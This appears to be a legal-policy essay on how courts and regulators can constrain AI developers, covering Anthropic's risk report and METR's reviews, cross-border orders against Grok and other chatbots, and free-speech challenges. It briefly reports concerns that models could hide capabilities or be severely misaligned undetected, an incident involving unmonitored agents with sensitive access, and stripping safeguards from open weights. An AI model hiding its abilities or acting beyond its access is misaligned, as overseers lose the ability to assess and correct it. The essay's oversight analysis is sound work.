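It's much harder to show that a model won't do something. Anthropic tried to in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which argued at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Part of the argument was that the models probably couldn't hide strong abilities from the company, and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely.

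METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

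Either side of a lawsuit could quote this review. A plaintiff who wanted to stop Anthropic's models would probably lose, because the reviewers thought a catastrophe unlikely. If Anthropic instead needed a license and had to show with confidence that its models were safe, it might be refused one, because the reviewers thought its evidence inadequate. When the science is this uncertain, the burden of proof matters more than whether a judge or an official reads the evidence.

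The reviewers' main reason for reassurance may not last. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the tasks were too easy to show the limits of what the model could do. In November, after METR had been given much fuller access, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the summer's models was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

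The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. In September, Amodei promised to give evaluators such as METR employee-like access, comparing the idea to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The October review was not lenient, so his argument is more convincing about METR's lack of power than about its honesty.

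Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early to talk about audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can check their judgment. Publishing it would help both courts and agencies, since neither can enforce a safety standard that nobody can state precisely.

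### The weight of an agency's view after *Loper Bright*

From 1984, under the *Chevron* rule, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's reading persuasive, and Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details.

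*Loper Bright* did not change how judges review an agency's factual findings. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science. If an agency found that a model could break into a hardened network, a judge would probably accept the finding as long as the agency had explained it. But a judge would decide independently whether using a chatbot from abroad counts as an export.

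The two kinds of question can be hard to separate. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, gave the example of when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the drug laws. An AI licensing law would raise many similar questions, such as when a retrained model counts as a new one. Congress could avoid years of litigation by expressly letting the agency define "frontier model" and "new model" and setting limits on those definitions that a judge could enforce.

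### Will lawsuits make companies publish less?

The nonprofits' complaint quotes the companies' own warnings against them. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the companies should write fewer warnings, and they could cut a lot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report revealed much that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, such as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. In September, Anthropic admitted that its first search for incidents, across about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed one, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A plaintiff could use its admission that it missed an incident as evidence of carelessness.

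American law already protects some kinds of candor. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Federal law also bars people suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. Congress could give similar protection to reports of AI incidents, though victims would lose useful evidence.

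Candor doesn't always lead to more lawsuits. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that after the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. But the hospitals could apologize to and pay individual patients, while the nonprofits want to stop the companies' main business.

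A law can require disclosure, which is the best reply to the worry about silence. Besides safety plans, California's 2025 law requires large developers to release a report with each new frontier model, and it normally gives them 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Securities law also requires disclosure. The warning about insurers that the nonprofits quote came from a filing in which Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors.

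A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee a useful report. California lets developers remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, and a company can satisfy most reporting rules with a few pages of general statements. It would have little legal reason to publish anything as detailed as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. To get that level of detail, a legislature would have to specify the tests and records it wants, or give an evaluator the right to collect them from the company.

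## Does a court order or a license work across borders?

A court order works on a foreign company only if the company has something the court can reach, such as money, staff or customers. A regulator that controls access to its market needs less, because it can keep a product out without collecting any money from the company. Neither can do much about a company that doesn't need the market, or about a model that people have already downloaded. In January 2026 governments tested these limits when they acted against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for making sexual images of real people.

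### Power over a foreign company

In the United States, plaintiffs can always sue a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In any other state, the claim has to arise from business the company directed at that state. New Mexico could sue Meta, which is based in California, because Meta runs its apps for people in New Mexico, and the resulting order covers only users there. European courts also look at where the harm happens. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people sue a company in the country where they live.

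A court with power over a company can also give orders about the company's conduct abroad. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court could stop a Texas resident from putting the Bulova name on watches he made and sold in Mexico City. The Court read trademark law more narrowly in 2023, so a judge today would examine more closely whether the law in question covers conduct abroad.

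Punishing disobedience is harder. Courts punish contempt with fines, seizures and arrests, which their officers can carry out only in their own country. Suppose a Dutch court orders Finch, which has no office or bank account in Europe, to add a self-harm filter costing $500,000, and sets a penalty of $100,000 a day. Finch can ignore the penalty as long as it keeps its money out of Europe. If the judge can also make Dutch internet providers block the chatbot, Finch could lose its Dutch customers. It will probably add the filter if those customers bring in $2 million a year, and leave the Dutch market if they bring in $20,000.

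### *Google v. Equustek*

The best-known attempt at a worldwide order arose from a lawsuit that Equustek, a Canadian hardware company, brought in 2011 against a distributor called Datalink for stealing its trade secrets and passing off its products. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017), Datalink ignored several Canadian orders and fled the country. A judge issued an arrest warrant for the main defendant, but the police had not caught him.

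Nobody accused Google of wrongdoing, but it did business in Canada and people found Datalink through its search engine. Google removed more than 300 Datalink websites from google.ca. According to Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction*, this wasn't enough because Datalink moved its products to new pages, buyers could use another country's version of Google, and most of the unlawful sales were to people outside Canada. In June 2014 a judge in British Columbia ordered Google to remove the sites from its results worldwide.

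Canada's Supreme Court upheld that order by seven votes to two on June 28, 2017 (Tomlinson, 2017, *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions, Supreme Court upholds worldwide Google blocking injunction*). The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not stop the harm. The dissenters objected that the supposedly temporary order had become permanent in practice and that it targeted a company that had done nothing wrong. They also doubted that it worked.

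Google went to court in California a month later. On November 2, 2017, Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States, because Section 230 protects a search engine from liability for what other people's websites contain. Equustek didn't file an opposition, and Davila didn't rule on Google's free-speech argument.

The Canadian majority had said that Google could ask for a change if the order made it break another country's law, and EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017) predicted that the California ruling would help Google get one. In April 2018, however, the British Columbia court refused to change the order, because no American law required Google to list Datalink's sites, so Google could obey the order without breaking American law.

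Google had been obeying the Canadian order all along. Although nobody could enforce the order in the United States, where Google is based, it worked worldwide because Google wanted to keep operating in Canada.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

A plaintiff who wins against a company with no local assets has to ask a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. Many American states have a statute for recognizing foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and penalties and doesn't cover injunctions. An American judge can still choose to enforce a foreign injunction out of respect for the other court.

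The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 commits its members to enforcing each other's civil judgments. It took effect between the European Union and Ukraine in September 2023, and for Britain in July 2025. The United States had signed it but not ratified it by then. Even among members, it would miss many of the orders that matter for AI:

- It doesn't cover interim measures, which rules out TROs and preliminary injunctions.
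- It excludes privacy and defamation cases.
- It excludes administrative matters, which would normally include a regulator's fine.
- In a claim for physical injury, the main rule requires the act that caused the harm to have happened in the country whose court gave the judgment.

The last rule fits software badly. If Finch's engineers in Ohio left out a safeguard and a girl in Leeds hurt herself, Finch could argue that the careless act happened in Ohio, so a British judgment wouldn't qualify. The judgment might still qualify on another ground, for example if Finch had a British branch involved in the dispute or had defended the case without contesting the court's jurisdiction.

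### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

The US Supreme Court limited federal injunctions in another way in *Trump v. CASA*, decided on June 27, 2025. President Trump had ordered officials to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, and several judges had barred the government from applying the policy to anyone. The Court held, six to three, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue such "universal" injunctions. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but may not set out to protect people who never sued.

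This limits whom an order can protect but not where the company has to obey it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music all night. A judge can help the plaintiff only by ordering the music turned down, which also helps everyone else on the street.

Only some AI safeguards can be limited to the plaintiffs in a case. If one family sues a chatbot company in federal court, the company could argue that a filter on that family's accounts gives them complete relief, and after *CASA* it might win. But a safeguard that keeps hacking agents inside a test environment can't be switched on for just one plaintiff, so an order requiring it would protect everybody.

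The ruling matters less for the largest AI cases. A state suing for its residents can seek relief for all of them, and plaintiffs can still bring class actions. The Court was interpreting the law that gives federal judges their powers, so the decision doesn't bind a California judge applying California law in the nonprofits' suit.

### Market access

A licensing regulator can act against a foreign company without a foreign court's help. If the company sells without permission, the state can order internet providers, app stores and payment firms to cut it off, and those firms usually have local offices and a strong interest in obeying. A court can do the same where the law allows. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court justice blocked Musk's social network X nationwide after it refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. He also took money from the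 Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another of Musk's companies. X complied, paid about $5 million in fines and was back in under six weeks.

Britain's experience shows that a company's size matters to enforcement across borders. Ofcom, the media regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against websites wherever they are based. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to Parliament, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of Ofcom's early targets were small overseas services, some of which had deliberately incorporated in places that reveal little about who owns them. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, expects larger companies to pay because they usually have British assets.

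Ofcom can ask a judge to have a site blocked only while the site is breaking the law. A site that owes a fine can block British visitors itself, and Ofcom then can't use a blocking order to make it pay. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow blocking for non-payment alone. The current rule still gives some protection, since a site that has blocked British visitors harms far fewer of them.

### Italy's orders against three chatbots

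Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to act against a chatbot, and it has acted against three. Its orders require a company to stop processing Italians' personal data. A chatbot can hardly run without doing that, so a company that obeys has to block Italian users.

The first order, in February 2023, went to Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, partly because the app had no real age check. The authority suspended that order a few months later on condition that Luka made changes. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million and found that the age checks were still deficient. There appears to be no public record of whether Luka has paid.

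Italy's data protection authority issued its ChatGPT order on March 30, 2023, ten days after a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy. The authority set out its conditions on April 11, and the service returned at the end of the month with clearer privacy notices and a question about users' age. During the ban, Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

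The order influenced OpenAI even though people could get around it, because OpenAI wanted to operate lawfully in Italy. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, because the case had passed to Ireland before the final decision. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that a company with no base in the EU answers to every member country's privacy regulator, while one with a base answers mainly to the regulator there. OpenAI had no base when ChatGPT launched. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days after the conversation fault, and Ireland's regulator recognized the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base on February 15, 2024.

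Other European regulators had handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which also has a poor record of collecting fines. According to the campaign group noyb, Ireland had collected 0.6% of its fines on large companies by September 2025, though much of the rest was under appeal. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by making the European Commission the enforcer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was much less cooperative with the authority. When Italian officials asked about its data practices in January 2025, it replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app was already gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website still worked. No fine appears to have followed. Yet around the start of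 2026, DeepSeek accepted binding commitments to Italy's competition authority about warning users of false answers, which suggests that a company that rejects one regulator may still cooperate with another that asks for less.

### The Grok affair

On December 29, 2025, X began letting users edit any picture on the platform with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images over the next 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) includes this estimate and most of the dates of xAI's changes.

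| Date in 2026 | Governments and courts | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | | Stronger filters against sexualized images of children |
| January 9 | | Only paying users can make images |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens an inquiry into X | |
| January 14 | | X stops the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| January 15 | The Philippines announces a block | |
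| January 20 | | Limits on images of real people apply worldwide, according to xAI |
| January 23 | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an inquiry; the Philippines has restored access | |
| February 1 | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions | |
| March 26 | An Amsterdam court orders xAI and X to stop | |

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Trajano's *Grok* (2026) attributes their speed partly to experience, since all three Southeast Asian governments had already blocked pornography or gambling sites and had the legal tools ready. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* found that users could easily get around the blocks with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

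All three governments let Grok back in return for promises. Malaysia's regulator lifted its block two days after meeting X's representatives, once the company had confirmed that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia received a written commitment to stronger technical safeguards and limits on some features, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). It's hard to say how much the blocks achieved, because X made its largest changes in the ten days after the first block, when Britain was also pressing the company.

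It was also unclear where the promises applied. In mid-January X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). By March X's lawyers were telling the Dutch court that the limits had applied everywhere since January 20.

**The Dutch order.** Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, filed its case on February 19, and the judge ruled five weeks later. The company's lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still make such images. But on March 9, the day it met those lawyers, Offlimits had used Grok to produce a video of a real man undressing, with no check for his consent. The lawyers also claimed that Grok could not produce child abuse material, while admitting that nobody had tested prompts with children's ages because doing so is illegal, and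 arguing that no company could guarantee perfect compliance. The judge thought these positions contradicted each other.

xAI also argued that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool. The judge answered that an injunction doesn't depend on whether xAI is liable for the images, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent them. The regulators in Southeast Asia had accepted the company's assurances, while the court had an opponent in the room with evidence that they were wrong.

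The order forbids xAI to produce nonconsensual undressing images of people living in the Netherlands, or to produce child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok while Grok's output violates the ban. Each of the three defendants owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day of violation, up to €10 million. A defendant that violated the order every day would reach the limit after 100 days, and Offlimits would have to return to court to seek further penalties.

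In Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026), Offlimits' lawyer says the companies must withdraw the undressing function everywhere. Offlimits (2026) says this is because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. The judge's summary in the Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026) is narrower and mentions only people living in the Netherlands and images made or spread there. He also found that he had no jurisdiction over the American company X Corp. where images of fictional children spread outside the Netherlands.

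Both readings can be right, because the ban protects Dutch residents, but a company that can't tell who they are can comply only by refusing everyone. In June Anthropic likewise shut off two models worldwide because it couldn't sort users by nationality. A geographic limit in an order therefore has little effect unless the company can tell whom it covers. A company can easily tell where a user is, but it is very hard to tell from a photograph where a stranger lives.

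Offlimits could collect from the third defendant, X's Irish company, once a Dutch court had fixed the amount, because EU countries enforce each other's judgments. To collect from xAI or X Corp. in the United States, it would need an American judge to enforce a foreign penalty. Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualized images after they told it the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

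Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, far more than the Dutch penalties. But the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find by searching. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it couldn't investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok app, only their spread on X and possibly the app's age checks. The Dutch judge could act against xAI itself because he applied general privacy and tort law, which doesn't depend on what kind of service a chatbot is.

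Ofcom's investigation of X was still open without a finding on October 14, nine months after it began, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom had found that accounts with unverified ages could see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own inquiry into X and xAI in February. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that the Labour politician Jess Asato wants the court to order permanent safeguards, after Grok made sexualized images of her.

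### Models that people have already downloaded

Every measure against Grok relied on xAI running the model on its own computers. DeepSeek, however, had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before Italy's order, under a license that lets anyone copy and change them. Italians could run a copy themselves or use one that another company hosted, and the authority's orders to DeepSeek could not affect either. Someone with a model's weights can also train out its safeguards, often quite cheaply.

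The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on December 3, 2026, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. The safeguards that a court or regulator imposes on a closed model therefore give others some months to prepare.

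Only a court or regulator with power over the developer can prevent publication. An American judge could order Amazon not to publish a model, but has no practical way to stop a Chinese laboratory with no presence in the United States from publishing one.

Courts and regulators can still reach the companies between a model's developer and its users, as Canadian courts reached Google after Datalink fled. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so most people use them through a hosting company. A judge can order that company to stop, or a regulator can require it to add filters. A site that distributes weights can take them down. But smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can upload them somewhere else, just as Datalink moved its products to a new page each time Google removed the old one.

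## Can a company go to court to block the conditions?

A company can appeal a court order that restricts its product, and it can ask a judge for an injunction against a law or an agency's decision. In 2026 judges ruled on such requests from xAI against two states and from Anthropic against the Defense Department, with mixed results, while a third state agreed to hold off on enforcement. The companies' main argument has been freedom of speech. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for cars or medical scanners, because chatbots produce text and American courts distrust licenses and injunctions that restrict speech.

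### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it happens, and US courts presume that it is unconstitutional. Licenses and injunctions are its two classic forms because both stop speech before anyone can judge it. English printers needed a government license until 1695, and Americans inherited the view that a free press meant above all having no such system. An injunction can be harsher than a criminal law because someone who defies it can usually be jailed for contempt even if the order was unconstitutional, whereas someone charged under an unconstitutional law can raise that as a defense.

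The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In the 1920s Minnesota let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and one judge closed Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, which had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting a gangster. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that a state may punish a publisher afterwards but generally can't stop publication in advance. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes left room for exceptions, such as reports of wartime troop movements, obscenity and incitement to violence.

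Dangerous technical information might fit one of those exceptions. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was lawful. A judge asked to stop a model that explains how to build weapons would face the same legal uncertainty, and probably the same problem that someone else could publish the information first.

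Licensing has its own rules. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, although the state conceded that it would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court threw out his conviction and set three conditions for any system that reviews speech in advance:

- the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time;
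- the court must decide promptly;
- the censor must prove that the speech is unprotected.

An ordinary product license fails all three *Freedman* requirements. Three years after *Freedman*, the Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. The FDA's average 510(k) review of a medical device takes far longer, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. A law that let a developer launch unless the government persuaded a judge within, say, 30 days to stop it would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge.

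AI licensing might not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without them, because the permits had nothing to do with what anyone planned to say. That reasoning arguably covers a license that depends on whether a model can break into a hardened network, but it clearly doesn't cover one that depends on the model's political answers, as China's does.

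### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, so it could still raise a free-speech defense later in the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

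Legal scholars disagree about whether a company could use the First Amendment to block the conditions. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it should cover most AI output because, although a program has no rights, its developers and readers do. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is trying to communicate the particular words a model generates, since its developers don't know what it will write. I think the argument from readers' rights is harder to rebut, because a ban on chatbots discussing abortion would burden readers no matter who "wrote" the replies.

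Many safeguards would survive even full speech protection. Garcia's claims concerned the app's design as well as its words, and an order to check ages or show a crisis line restricts much less speech than a ban on a topic. Later rulings have not settled the issue. The New Mexico judge restricted romantic conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors, but he declined to order changes to the company's recommendation algorithms because of speech concerns.

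The April order that locked one man out of ChatGPT raises the question of users' free-speech rights. To support its objection, OpenAI could cite *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media because it blocked so much lawful activity along with the dangerous kind. The lock also blocked harmless uses, such as asking for a recipe. But it covered only one company's products for about three weeks, and the man could use any other chatbot. OpenAI had also suspended him voluntarily, which the First Amendment allows because it restricts only the government.

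The order was weaker on procedure. In 1968 the Court overturned a ten-day ban on a white supremacist group's rally because the judge had not tried to notify the group before issuing it. The judge in the ChatGPT case heard from OpenAI, but the man whose access was at stake was not a party.

### Is releasing a model speech?

Publishing a model's weights raises a different issue, because the government would be stopping the developer from sharing a file. The closest precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed a license under export rules to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the requirement was a prior restraint without *Freedman*'s safeguards, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules,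 so the opinion is not binding precedent.

Source code has a stronger claim to protection as speech than weights, which no person can read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an injunction against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A rule against publishing weights that enable cyberattacks would probably survive for the same reason. The June directive against Anthropic, which rested on export law, could have tested this, but it ended before any court ruled.

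### xAI's suits against three states

None of the state laws that xAI has challenged requires permission before a release, so courts apply ordinary free-speech rules and the usual test for a preliminary injunction in these cases.

| Date in 2026 | State law | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | California: publish summaries of training data | Judge refuses to block it | xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win |
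| April 27 | Colorado: prevent discrimination by AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions | Enforcement paused by agreement | Legislators might replace the law |
| July 31 | Minnesota: no AI tools that "nudify" photos of real people | Judge refuses a TRO | xAI had waited nearly three months |
| September 4 | Minnesota, same law | Judge refuses a preliminary injunction | The delay, and a balance of harms that favored the state |
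| October 2 | Minnesota, same law | Appeals court blocks it during the appeal | None given |

The California judge objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company that challenges a law before facing enforcement has the same problem Tamlyn Hunt had in Hawaii, which is that the harm it fears looks speculative.

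In Colorado, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the two argued the law forced developers to build "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity into their models. The state's attorney general then joined them in asking for a pause. The court's order shielded companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion. The court did not rule on the motion, because on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law centered on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuit probably did more to speed up the rewrite than to cause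 it.

In *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), xAI challenged Minnesota's law, which allows penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI argues that the law covers some consensual images and holds companies responsible for what users create even when safeguards are in place. Speech claims normally help a company show irreparable harm, because the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable. But xAI sued only days before the law took effect, and Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused a temporary restraining order, reasoning that the delay suggested the harm was not immediate.

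In September Frank also denied the preliminary injunction, finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). By then xAI had told the court that it had disabled the function for users in Minnesota. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, notes that disabling it weakened xAI's request, and that Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. A company that complies while it sues therefore avoids the fines but has less imminent harm to show a judge.

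The federal appeals court in St. Louis granted the injunction anyway on October 2, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is a victory for xAI but gives others little guidance, because it doesn't explain whether the judges doubted the law's wording, its penalties or the idea of holding a toolmaker responsible.

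### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute reversed the usual roles, because the company was setting conditions for the government. In February 2026 it refused to drop its objections to the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work, as Huamani (2026) describes in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

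In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She thought Anthropic was likely to prove that officials were punishing it for criticizing them, because the department's records gave the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The government appealed. In August she ruled for Anthropic without a trial, and her *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) explains why she didn't believe the security rationale. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and afterwards the department kept negotiating with the company, telling it "we are very close here".

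The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears challenges under the other statute directly, reached the opposite result. On April 8 it declined to suspend that designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2-1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work.

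On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

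The two courts put different weight on motive. Lin examined why officials had acted, while Katsas asked whether their stated fear was reasonable, which is a much easier test for the government to pass. A developer refused a license on national-security grounds would probably face a test closer to Katsas's unless it had evidence of retaliation. Anthropic had such evidence because officials attacked it in public, but a more discreet administration would leave less evidence.

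### Can federal policy override the states?

Federal law can displace state law (preemption). Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts will also set aside a state rule that makes it impossible to obey federal law or obstructs its purpose. A state judge's injunction can be preempted just as a state statute can, because both impose duties under state law. Preemption must rest on the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorized, so a president's policy preference is not enough.

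President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), works around that limit. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and told the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to look for ways to preempt those laws. One suggested argument for the task force is that states unlawfully regulate commerce beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) by letting California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

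On July 1 the FTC proposed a policy statement aimed at laws that push companies to change a model's truthful answers. Its example was Colorado's AI law, which the state had already replaced. The agency argues that such a law conflicts with the federal ban on deception. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's announcement that its drug labels overrode state lawsuits, and upheld the damages awarded to a musician who had lost her arm to a badly administered drug.

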